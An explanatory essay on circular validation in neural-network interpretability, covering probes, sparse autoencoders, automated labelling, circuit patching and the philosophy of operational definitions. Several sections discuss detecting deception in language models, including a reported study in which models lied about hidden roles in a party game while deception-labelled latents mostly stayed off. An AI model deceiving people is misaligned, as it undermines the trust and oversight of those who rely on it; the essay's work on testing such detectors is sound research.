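# Circular validation in interpretability: when a method defines the measure by which it is judged

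## How interpretability turns a network's internals into measurements

Interpretability research examines the internals of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Developers design the training process for a modern language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text), but that process sets the model's millions or billions of numbers, and developers don't know in advance what those numbers compute. Researchers try to explain the computation by naming parts of the network, such as a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge or a "direction" for deception, and they report scores as evidence that these parts exist.

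Circular validation is a test whose favourable result follows, wholly or partly, from how someone defined or selected the thing being tested. Interpretability is unusually prone to it because there is no independent list of what a language model contains. Researchers checking whether a method has found the model's features usually have little to go on except the method's own output and scores computed from it. Many of the field's definitions are also operational, meaning that they define a thing by the procedure used to detect or measure it, so whether a good score means anything depends on the details of that procedure.

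### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and outputs another list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this step as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(l)}$ stands for the activations, the numbers that layer $l$ outputs. A list of 1,000 activations is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometry.

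Most neurons (the individual numbers in the list) do not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers turned from neurons to directions. A direction is an arrow $d$ of length one in the activation space, and the dot product $d \cdot x = \sum_j d_j x_j$ measures how far the activations $x$ extend along it.

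Two hypotheses give researchers a reason to study directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a property as a direction, and that distance along the direction corresponds to the property's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works as long as only a few are present at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports decent support for the weak claim that some properties are represented linearly, but says that, for at least some models, experiments have refuted the strong claim that all of them are.

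A feature is a property that a network supposedly represents internally. Even a two-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, and nothing in the space itself shows which ones are meaningful, so every procedure for finding features needs its own rule for choosing among them.

### Probes

The simplest rule starts from a property that the researcher already has in mind. She collects texts, labels each one (this name belongs to a basketball player, that one doesn't), records the model's activations on them, and fits a small classifier called a probe. Usually it is a logistic regression:

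$$p(\text{property} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Fitting finds the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ that best separate the two sets of texts. The resulting measurement is the probe's accuracy on texts held back from the fitting. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of 113 such yes-or-no tasks for Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models. The tasks include the basketball question and deciding whether a tweet is happy.

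A probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, which is weaker than the usual conclusion that the model represents the property. Joshi and colleagues explain the difference using refusal (a chatbot declining a harmful request). An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal, and the probe would then be just as accurate. The labels are another problem, because a probe for deception finds whatever separates the texts someone labeled deceptive from the rest. If the deceptive texts happen to be longer, the probe can succeed by detecting length.

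### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $F$ numbers, where $F$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$:

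$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active unit:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

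$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which applies to every active unit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length of $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ because training could otherwise lower it without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ units with the largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

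Each unit, together with its dictionary direction, is a latent. Many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, call it a "feature", but Sharkey and colleagues note that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to several different ideas. The choice of word matters for circularity because a latent is a candidate for a feature, and calling it a feature from the start assumes what the paper's evidence was supposed to establish.

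An SAE yields numbers such as the reconstruction error and the average count of active latents. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, although people usually conclude that the latents are the model's own concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of training as a sparse basis that minimises reconstruction error on the training data, and other dictionaries may do that equally well. Bricken and colleagues, who were among the first to train SAEs on a language model, looked for a simple metric of success and wrote that they had found nothing satisfactory. They also took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

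### Interventions and faithfulness scores

Probes and SAEs analyse a network's activations without changing them. An intervention changes the activations during a run, and the researcher compares the output with what it would otherwise have been. She can set a component to zero or to its average (ablation), copy in its value from a run on another text (patching), or add or amplify a direction (steering). In causal inference notation, she compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where $h$ is the part she overwrites, $\tilde{h}$ is its new value and $y$ is the behaviour she is studying.

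Researchers measure an intervention by the change in behaviour it causes, such as a rise in the refusal rate, and usually conclude that they have found the mechanism of refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept only the narrower conclusion that intervening at that place in the network changes refusal under the conditions tested. Intervening elsewhere might also change refusal, and the effect might differ on new prompts.

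Faithfulness scores turn the idea around. The researcher leaves the proposed explanation in place, knocks out everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For a circuit $C$, meaning a subset of components that supposedly carries out some task, a common form is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component knocked out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model on this measure. The researcher picks $m$, the prompts, and what "knocked out" means in practice.

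Researchers can run the same kind of test on an SAE by replacing the network's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also cite a performance drop in GPT-2 small of 10% with SAEs trained on text from the task and 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

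Effects on the output can serve as a check on the result of the SAE's training because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the training doesn't use them.

### Labels and their scores

A dictionary of millions of latents is too large for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each latent. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is typical. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and records when each latent is active. For each latent, an explainer model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70b Instruct) receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A scorer model then receives the description and other excerpts and tries to predict the latent's behaviour.

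The automated interpretability score is a number for how well those predictions match, and it comes in several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation $\hat{a}_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the correlation with the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

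In detection, the task is only to say whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the task is to say whether the marks are in the right places. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that uses no labels. A language model is given four excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right one time in five.

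Small choices in these set-ups have large effects on what a score means. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each label on 14 excerpts, ten chosen at random and four from places where the latent is active. The score is accuracy, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the scorer may answer "None". Because a latent is off on nearly all random text, a scorer that always answers "None" gets about 10 out of 14, or 71%, whatever the label is. A score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly above what a scorer can get while ignoring the label.

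The label also depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues find that using only the excerpts that activate the latent most strongly often produces a narrow description that misses the rest of its activity, while sampling evenly across activation levels can produce one too broad to be useful.

A high score shows that a description helps to predict when a latent is active. Joshi and colleagues count this as a correlation, not yet as evidence about the latent's causal role. Yet researchers usually conclude from a high score that the latent stands for the concept in the label. Peng and colleagues say explicitly that they "operationalize" concepts through natural-language descriptions, and they add that the field has no consensus on how to score them.

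### One latent from start to finish

Latent 34M/31164353 is probably the most famous latent. It comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic in 2024.

Templeton and colleagues chose to study the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, because it takes less compute to work with than the alternative. They studied it halfway through the model because they expected abstract features there. They trained three SAEs, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and set the penalty to $\lambda = 5$. Low loss at that setting tended to go with latents that looked interpretable, though they had "little confidence" that it was the best choice. Training then determined what each latent responded to. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never came on in a sample of 10 million tokens. The latent in question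 did come on, and its strongest activations were essentially all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers named it after the bridge.

To measure how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent, Templeton and colleagues wrote a rubric running from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies it) and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade about 1,000 activations. The strong activations matched the label very well, while weaker ones included other tourist attractions and similar bridges. A critic complained in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, which seems a fair but partial answer. The rubric also measures only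 whether the bridge is present when the latent is active. They found it hard to quantify whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present, so they offer a spot check instead, showing that the latent responds strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

They then steered the model by clamping the latent to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This would be hard to dismiss as an echo of the label, since the label came from texts where the latent was on and they steered where it was off. But no text in their dataset activates the latent anywhere near that strongly.

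Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the public announcement, described the result as "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", one of millions found in the model's "mind". To get from the activations to that phrase, people chose the layer, the dictionary size, the penalty, the wording of the label, the rubric and the strength of the clamp. They also chose to display this latent because it had a straightforward interpretation.

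### Construct, reliability and validity

Other sciences have long worried about this kind of gap and have terms for it. The construct is the property a measurement is meant to capture, as distinct from the score it yields. Reliability is how closely a measurement's results agree when it is repeated, and validity is how well it captures the construct.

A man steps on a bathroom scale ten times and it reads 74 kg each time, so the scale is reliable. But he weighs 71 kg. The spring is off, so every reading is wrong, and another hundred readings wouldn't reveal the error. If he uses the reading to measure his fitness, the problem is worse, because even an accurate scale would measure weight, which is a different construct.

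Unreliability does at least show up on repetition. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied this test to automated interpretability scores, using the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small research model, agreement was 0.86 when the researchers only reworded the labels. It fell to −0.02, effectively no agreement, when they drew a new random set of example texts. They stress that they tested only reliability, not validity, and that reliability is a precondition for validity.

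Repeatability is only a precondition for measurement, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents, stores fuzzing tests in which the latent's strongest token is almost always in the exact centre of the excerpt. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked and never looks at the label. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code.) Over 500 latents of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for language models that had read the labels. It gives the same answers on every repetition, yet it measures nothing about the label. The language models don't seem to have relied on the same rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it was wrong, but their score alone could not have shown this.

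A man can test his scale with a 20 kg weight because the weight's mass doesn't depend on that scale. If the scale reads 23 kg, he knows it is wrong. But if he defined "weight" as whatever the scale displays, the object would weigh 23 kg and no reading could ever be an error. An interpretability researcher who defines a feature as whatever a well-trained SAE finds is in much the same position, because it is unclear what could count as the SAE being wrong.

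## The ways a validation can assume what it sets out to test

Few tests in interpretability are as circular as checking a scale against its own display. More often, a test could have failed in some respects but not in the one people care about, so it helps to work out which results were possible and which would have counted against the claim.

Neuroscientists have a longer history with this problem. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that accepts a model on the strength of a test it was almost certain to pass. In terms of probability, what matters is how much likelier a pass is when the claim is true than when it is false:

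$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

If true claims pass a test 95% of the time and false ones pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9.5. If false claims pass 90% of the time, it multiplies them by only about 1.06. A test is circular when the ratio of these two pass rates is close to 1. The claim may still be true, and Rubinov accepts that circular analyses don't rule out progress, but they are weak evidence of it.

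### A definition that leaves nothing to test

Suppose a researcher stipulates that feature $k$ is present in a text exactly when latent $k$ is active on it. She then measures how reliably the latent detects the feature:

$$P(\text{latent } k \text{ active} \mid \text{feature } k \text{ present}) = P(\text{latent } k \text{ active} \mid \text{latent } k \text{ active}) = 1$$

If a researcher defines a feature as present exactly when an SAE latent is active, the detection rate is 100% for any latent that is ever active, in any network, however badly she trained the SAE. She can run the network to find out whether the latent is active on a particular text, but this doesn't test whether the latent and the feature agree, because her definition guarantees that they agree on every text.

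The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl excluded attributes defined entirely by the test that measures them from their 1955 account of construct validity. As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes them, construct validation applies when someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined". If the operation is the whole definition, there is no further attribute that the test could fail to measure.

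Researchers rarely write such a definition out. They tend to adopt it through the habit of calling latents "features", as when they report how many features they found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, is more careful and treats the SAE as a proposed coordinate system "whose scientific status must be tested".

### Reusing the examples behind a label

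Validation can be circular when a researcher reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly, writes a label such as "deception" to describe them, and then cites the same texts as evidence that the label fits. The circularity comes from reusing the examples. The label isn't true by definition, because people can judge whether a text is deceptive without looking at the latent.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, describe "double dipping" as using one dataset both to select something and to analyse the selection. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the resulting bias in a simulated brain region that responded equally to two conditions, A and B. The researchers used noisy data to choose the region's boundaries, looking for places that responded more to A than to another condition,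 D. When they then measured the region on the same data, its response to A appeared to exceed its response to B at $p < 0.01$. The distortion disappeared with independent data. *Double dipping in science* (Scientifically Sound, 2019) cites a review that found circular analyses in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers from leading journals.

Selecting latents because they differ between two kinds of input, then citing that difference as evidence, is circular, and SAEs increase the risk because they offer so many latents to choose from. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks, for each layer, the two latents whose activations differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs, then reports that they separate the two clearly. Choosing the largest difference guarantees some separation. Among 16,384 independent latents with no real difference, the largest gap between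 the two averages would still be about four standard errors. The separation in the paper looks too clean to be due to chance, since some of the latents are almost fully on for one kind of input and off for the other. But the inputs also differ in what they instruct the model to do, so the selected latents may respond to an instruction to lie rather than to deception itself.

The standard way of scoring labels avoids the crude form of reuse because the scorer makes predictions on new text, as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes. Published prompts show this separation between explainer and scorer. The explainer's prompt in *C²R* (2026) lists documents in order of activation strength, while the scorer's prompt in *DLM-Scope* (2026) contains only a short explanation and a shuffled list of texts, with the active words unmarked.

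Such a score can be low, and a label with a high score can still do worse on a different test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took 300 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on newly generated sentences. In one comparison, their F1 score (which combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that are predicted) was 0.56, against 0.00 when labels and neurons were paired at random. The labels were clearly informative, but they missed a good deal. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that these scores measure the quality of an explanation, not whether the latent is a genuine part of the model's computation, a limit that testing on new text doesn't remove.

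### A latent called "deception"

In an invented example, a researcher collects the 20 texts on which a latent is most active, finds that 18 of them are deceptive, and labels the latent "deception". She then reports that the label fits 90% of the texts, but this figure is at risk of being circular because she chose the label using those same texts.

A researcher might read 20 texts that activate a latent, label it "deception" because 18 of them involve deception, and report that the label fits 90% of the texts. This result had little chance of counting against the label, because she chose the label to fit the same texts. If 18 of them had been recipes, she would have called the latent "recipes" and reported 90% again. The figure could have been low if the texts had nothing in common, so it is evidence that they share a theme. It doesn't show that the theme is deception rather than something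 that often accompanies it, such as exaggerated politeness.

She then collects 200 new texts of each of four kinds, without using the latent to choose them. Sarcastic writers say false things and expect readers to notice, and novelists describe invented events without trying to fool anyone. If the latent represents deception, it should be mostly inactive on sarcasm and fiction. The table shows her results and results that would have supported the label.

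| New texts (200 of each kind; all figures invented) | Latent active: her results | Latent active: results that would have supported the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 (30%) | 170 (85%) |
| Sarcastic | 110 (55%) | 6 (3%) |
| Fictional | 90 (45%) | 10 (5%) |
| Honest and literal | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |

Each of these figures could have come out well or badly. With the results in the last column, 170 of the 190 active texts, or 89%, would have been deceptive. In her results, 60 of the 264 active texts are deceptive, or 23%, which is slightly worse than the 25% she would get by picking texts at random from the four groups. The latent is also inactive on 70% of the deceptive texts. A label like "statements that are not literally true" would fit better.

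If she had compared only deceptive texts with honest ones, 60 of the 64 active texts would have been deceptive, and she could have reported 94%. Including the sarcastic and fictional texts tests what psychologists call discriminant validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) states the general requirement that a test's findings correlate with, "and only with", tests for similar phenomena.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found something similar in real models. They put language models into a party game in which a player with a hidden role gains by lying about it, and all 38 models lied at least once. Using a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, they checked latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, were off during most of the lies, and only one, labelled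 "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-labelled latents up or down didn't stop the lying, although similar changes to banana-related latents did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they ran between 2 and 30 games per model. The latents may also have been inactive because one labelled "deception and betrayal", for example, responds to text about betrayal, which a lying player has no reason to write.

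A bad label doesn't mean that the activations contain no information about lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses. The SAE activations separated responses that made the trade from those that refused. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the latents whose averages differed most between the two groups, which guaranteed some difference. One of the top latents was labeled "Quantity fields in structured data". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) offers a better comparison, in which probes on the SAE activations of Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as probes on the model's original activations.

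### Patching finds a circuit and patching confirms it

Testing on new texts doesn't help when the search and the test rest on the same assumption. For example, a researcher might look for the circuit behind indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". She patches the network's components one at a time, overwriting each one's value with its value from another prompt, and keeps those that change the answer. To verify the circuit, she patches the components she kept and finds that the answer changes. Both steps assume that overwriting a component reveals its normal role. If overwriting puts the network into a state that ordinary text never produces, a component can look important in both steps because of that state rather than its normal role.

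*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, sensibly separates discovering a circuit from verifying it causally, but both steps usually intervene on the same activations. Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards of evidence for claims about network internals, uses the term "pipeline convergence" for cases where one method's output feeds into another, which makes their agreement circular. In its example, activation patching discovers a circuit, and path patching, which overwrites connections between components, then "confirms" it. The same problem occurs outside interpretability. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias or a measurement convention.

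Labels can also inherit shared assumptions. In OpenAI's original method for labelling neurons, GPT-4 both wrote the explanation and simulated the neuron from it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes that an explainer could misunderstand a concept and still get a high score if the simulator shares the misunderstanding. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) rated new labels by their similarity to OpenAI's labels, mostly for neurons on which OpenAI's own score was high. A new label that corrected a mistake in OpenAI's label would therefore score lower. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's labels were not ground truth, and it also uses puzzles with known answers.

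A shared assumption makes it easier for a false claim to pass, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied intervention tests to six circuits from the literature, and those discovered in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

Researchers can also estimate how often false claims would pass. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits with high faithfulness, and warns that a high-scoring circuit might be an artefact of that reward. One extra check substitutes a random set of connections of the same size, which should score badly if the particular connections matter. Another tests whether the search recovers the components of published circuits, on the grounds that people found those circuits without using the reward. That check is less independent than it looks, since people often use patching too.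 According to *Mechanistic Validity*, the published IOI circuit came mainly from activation patching and a method that measures each component's direct contribution to the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used a test that doesn't share the assumption of the search. They chose latents from statistical associations in ordinary prompts and then tested them by ablation. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose that example after the fact, but the wider results point the same way. Across four model–SAE pairs, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 17–35% of the cases where there was one. Predictions from gradients, which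 measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91–97%. The probes did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because they read only the last token position and predict no change for a latent that is off there. Because a good discovery score didn't guarantee a good ablation result, a good result would have been informative.

### One description for the texts and the marking scheme

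The remaining form starts from a written description of a concept, such as "deception means stating something that is not true". A language model uses the description to write examples with and without deception, and the researcher takes the difference between the studied model's average activations on the two sets as the deception direction. She then steers the studied model with this direction and has a judge model score the results using the same description. Anthropic's persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from a pipeline of this kind. If the description is poor, the examples and the scores contain the same mistake and still agree.

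The invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Under this description, sarcastic and fictional texts count as deceptive, so 260 of the latent's 264 active texts are now "deceptive", or 98%. The latent behaves exactly as it did when the figure was 23%. Only the marking scheme has changed. (The figure for picking texts at random rises as well, from 25% to 75%.)

Part of such a test can still fail, since steering might do nothing and the judge would then give low marks. So the test shows whether the direction changes the output in the way described, but not whether the description captures deception. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a related argument about testing language-model judges. To test a judge with an edited text, researchers need to know whether the edit changes the correct verdict. They can't tell this from the text alone, and a pipeline that uses a model's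 output to decide it is circular.

A validation can use texts generated from the description it is testing, as long as something other than the description determines the score. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a method called SASC that generates texts from a candidate description and then measures how strongly the network component responds to them. The component receives the texts without the description, so a description of the wrong thing should get a low score.

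### The Mechanistic Validity case study

*Mechanistic Validity* makes the charge of circularity against SAEs most directly. The website sorts evidence under five types of validity and gives each claim a verdict. Its landing page and reader's guide name no author or institution. One page, *Interpretive Validity*, is dated 16 May 2026, and a leftover style page lists plugins to install and features to explore. The site is best treated as an anonymous work in progress and judged only on its arguments.

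Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features places them, as a class, between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", its lowest verdicts. It lists what should be true if a latent really stands for its label, and how well each prediction has held up. The prediction that steering changes the output is marked "Sometimes", and the prediction that the latent is off on related texts that don't match the label is marked "Rarely tested". The prediction that the latent is active on matching texts is marked "Circular", because the label came from those same examples. The case study also argues that "the instrument creates the object", because an SAE constructs the set of features, while probes and circuits measure properties the model already has. It adds that many of the features may still be real.

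The objection to reusing the strongest examples is correct, but it doesn't apply to the standard pipeline, which scores labels on new text. The claim that training creates the object also goes too far. Training does construct the dictionary's directions, but from the network's activations, and a probe's direction comes from fitting too. Once the SAE exists, its training doesn't determine whether a given latent will be active during a lie or whether steering along it will change an answer. An SAE is better described as constructing a list of candidates, and researchers need other evidence to find out whether the network uses them.

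The site's details need checking against the primary papers. Some of its numbers are hypothetical, such as the 20 components shared by two methods' versions of the IOI circuit, which it introduces with "suppose". In its sketch of steering strengths, output becomes incoherent at ten times typical activation and above, but Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate latent to ten times its *maximum* and the model described itself as the bridge. Other citations are more reliable. The site credits Méloux and colleagues (2025) with showing that several circuits can be equally faithful for one task, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites them for much the same point.

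### Stipulated definitions

A defender of operational definitions might argue that they do no harm. Scientists often stipulate definitions, and a stipulation can't be false. If "feature $k$" is short for "whatever activates latent $k$", two laboratories with the same SAE can discuss it without confusion. Mechanistic Validity itself describes some structural claims about weight matrices as almost self-verifying, because the construct is the measurement, and those claims mislead nobody.

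This reply is right as long as the name implies no more than the definition does. "Deception" implies more, because people already know what deception is. A company that installs the latent as a lie detector will expect it to be active when the model lies and inactive when the model writes satire. The researcher in the invented example could defend her label by saying that the model's own concept of deception includes sarcasm and leaves out most lies. This defense is consistent, but it makes the label useless to the company. If she wants "deception" to keep its ordinary meaning, she has to count the 30% as a failure.

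A network might well use different categories from English speakers. If a latent labeled "deception" matches that word poorly, the label is wrong, but the latent may still be meaningful.

### Circularity and Goodhart effects

Researchers who distrust a score often invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. The complaint is related to circularity but has a different logical structure. A Goodhart effect needs a target $T$ and a separate measure $M$ that tracks it imperfectly. In the simplest case,

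$$M = T + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid M > c] > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error, independent of $T$, and $c$ is a cut-off. Choosing candidates with high scores also favours those with lucky errors, so the chosen ones are on average worse than their scores suggest.

If the target is defined as the measure, so that $T = M$, the error is zero for every candidate, and no amount of selection can make the two diverge. A strict operationalist, for whom finding features *means* scoring well on some test, therefore can't say without contradiction that a laboratory tuned its SAEs until the score rose but found no more features. *MechRL* warns that a circuit with high faithfulness might be an artefact of the reward. This warning makes sense only if being a genuine circuit takes more than high faithfulness.

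If tuning for label scores weakens their correlation with steering effects, she can still report the weaker correlation. But she has to describe the two as measurements of different constructs, and she can't add that the label score has become a worse measure of its own construct.

Circular validation is also flawed from the first run, whereas a Goodhart effect can spoil a score that began as a reasonable guide, for example if a laboratory trains a thousand SAEs and publishes the one with the best labels. The two problems overlap in double dipping, where picking the latent with the largest gap also selects for errors that happened to enlarge that gap. Testing on new texts removes this inflation, but it does not change a detection rate that is 100% by definition.

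## What philosophers of measurement say about concepts defined by their tests

The idea that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it began as an explicit proposal in physics. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about it for a century, mostly using length, temperature and intelligence tests as examples. They wanted to know how a measurement can be wrong when nobody has a better one to compare it with. Interpretability researchers face the same question, and the older cases are easier to judge because we know how some of them turned out.

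### Bridgman on length

Percy Bridgman was a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) traces Bridgman's philosophy partly to a practical problem. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ones to measure the pressure. The other influence was Einstein, who asked how an observer would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time. The answer depends on how the observer is moving, though physicists had assumed it was the same for everyone.

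Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that physicists should have been asking how each of their concepts is measured. To find an object's length, someone lays a rod against it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod along and counts. In his view, known as operationalism, fixing these operations also fixes the concept, because "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations."

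Bridgman concluded that two sets of operations define two concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. A surveyor, for example, measures one baseline with a tape, then sights distant points from its ends and calculates the other distances from the angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Bridgman called length measured this way "optical" and length measured with a rod "tactual". He thought physicists were entitled to use one word for both only because the two methods had so far given the same numbers wherever anyone could apply both, which excludes the distances to stars.

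At the other end of the scale, he found circular reasoning. Physicists gave the diameter of an electron as about $10^{-13}$ cm, which they calculated by putting experimental data into equations derived from the theory of electromagnetism. It was an open question whether that theory held at such small distances. To test it, they would have needed to measure lengths at that scale, but they could get such lengths only by assuming the theory.

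### Boring on intelligence

Psychologists had their own version four years before Bridgman's book. In 1923, Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a starting definition, to keep until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people usually quote it as a joke or a confession. He already knew that people's scores changed little when they repeated a test, and that a different test put them in roughly the same order. He inferred that the tests shared a "common factor".

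Boring still relied on the definition more than one should rely on a starting point. Critics complained that the tests rewarded speed and so penalised people who worked slowly and accurately. Boring replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. He mentioned army surgeons who scored low but were good at their jobs, and concluded that they had probably acquired their skill relatively late. If intelligence is whatever the tests test, a competent surgeon with a low score can't be evidence that the test missed some of his intelligence. Boring did warn readers that the ordinary word means much more than this, and he regretted that psychologists hadn't picked a technical term.

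### Too many concepts and no errors

The objection that Bridgman's view multiplies concepts came within a year of his book. As Green recounts in *Operationism again*, L. J. Russell pointed out in 1928 that if a ruler and triangulation define different concepts of length, then so do two different rulers, two people using the same ruler, or one person using it on two occasions. Bridgman couldn't easily dismiss this, because he insisted that any detail of a procedure might matter. For example, he asked whether a physicist measuring a moving street car should jump on from behind or let the car pick him up from in front. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, later complained that operationalism would leave science with an endless number of concepts of length and temperature, when its aim is a unified account.

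Bridgman could reply that procedures may share a name when their results agree. Green thinks agreement means nothing unless there is a concept, separate from the operations, that they agree about. A thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly might both read 37. Green's claim seems too strong, because although one coincidence shows nothing, it would be a remarkable discovery if the thermometer and the tape agreed for everyone, in sickness and health. But Green is right that we would then want to know why they agreed, and the natural explanation would refer to something other than the two procedures.

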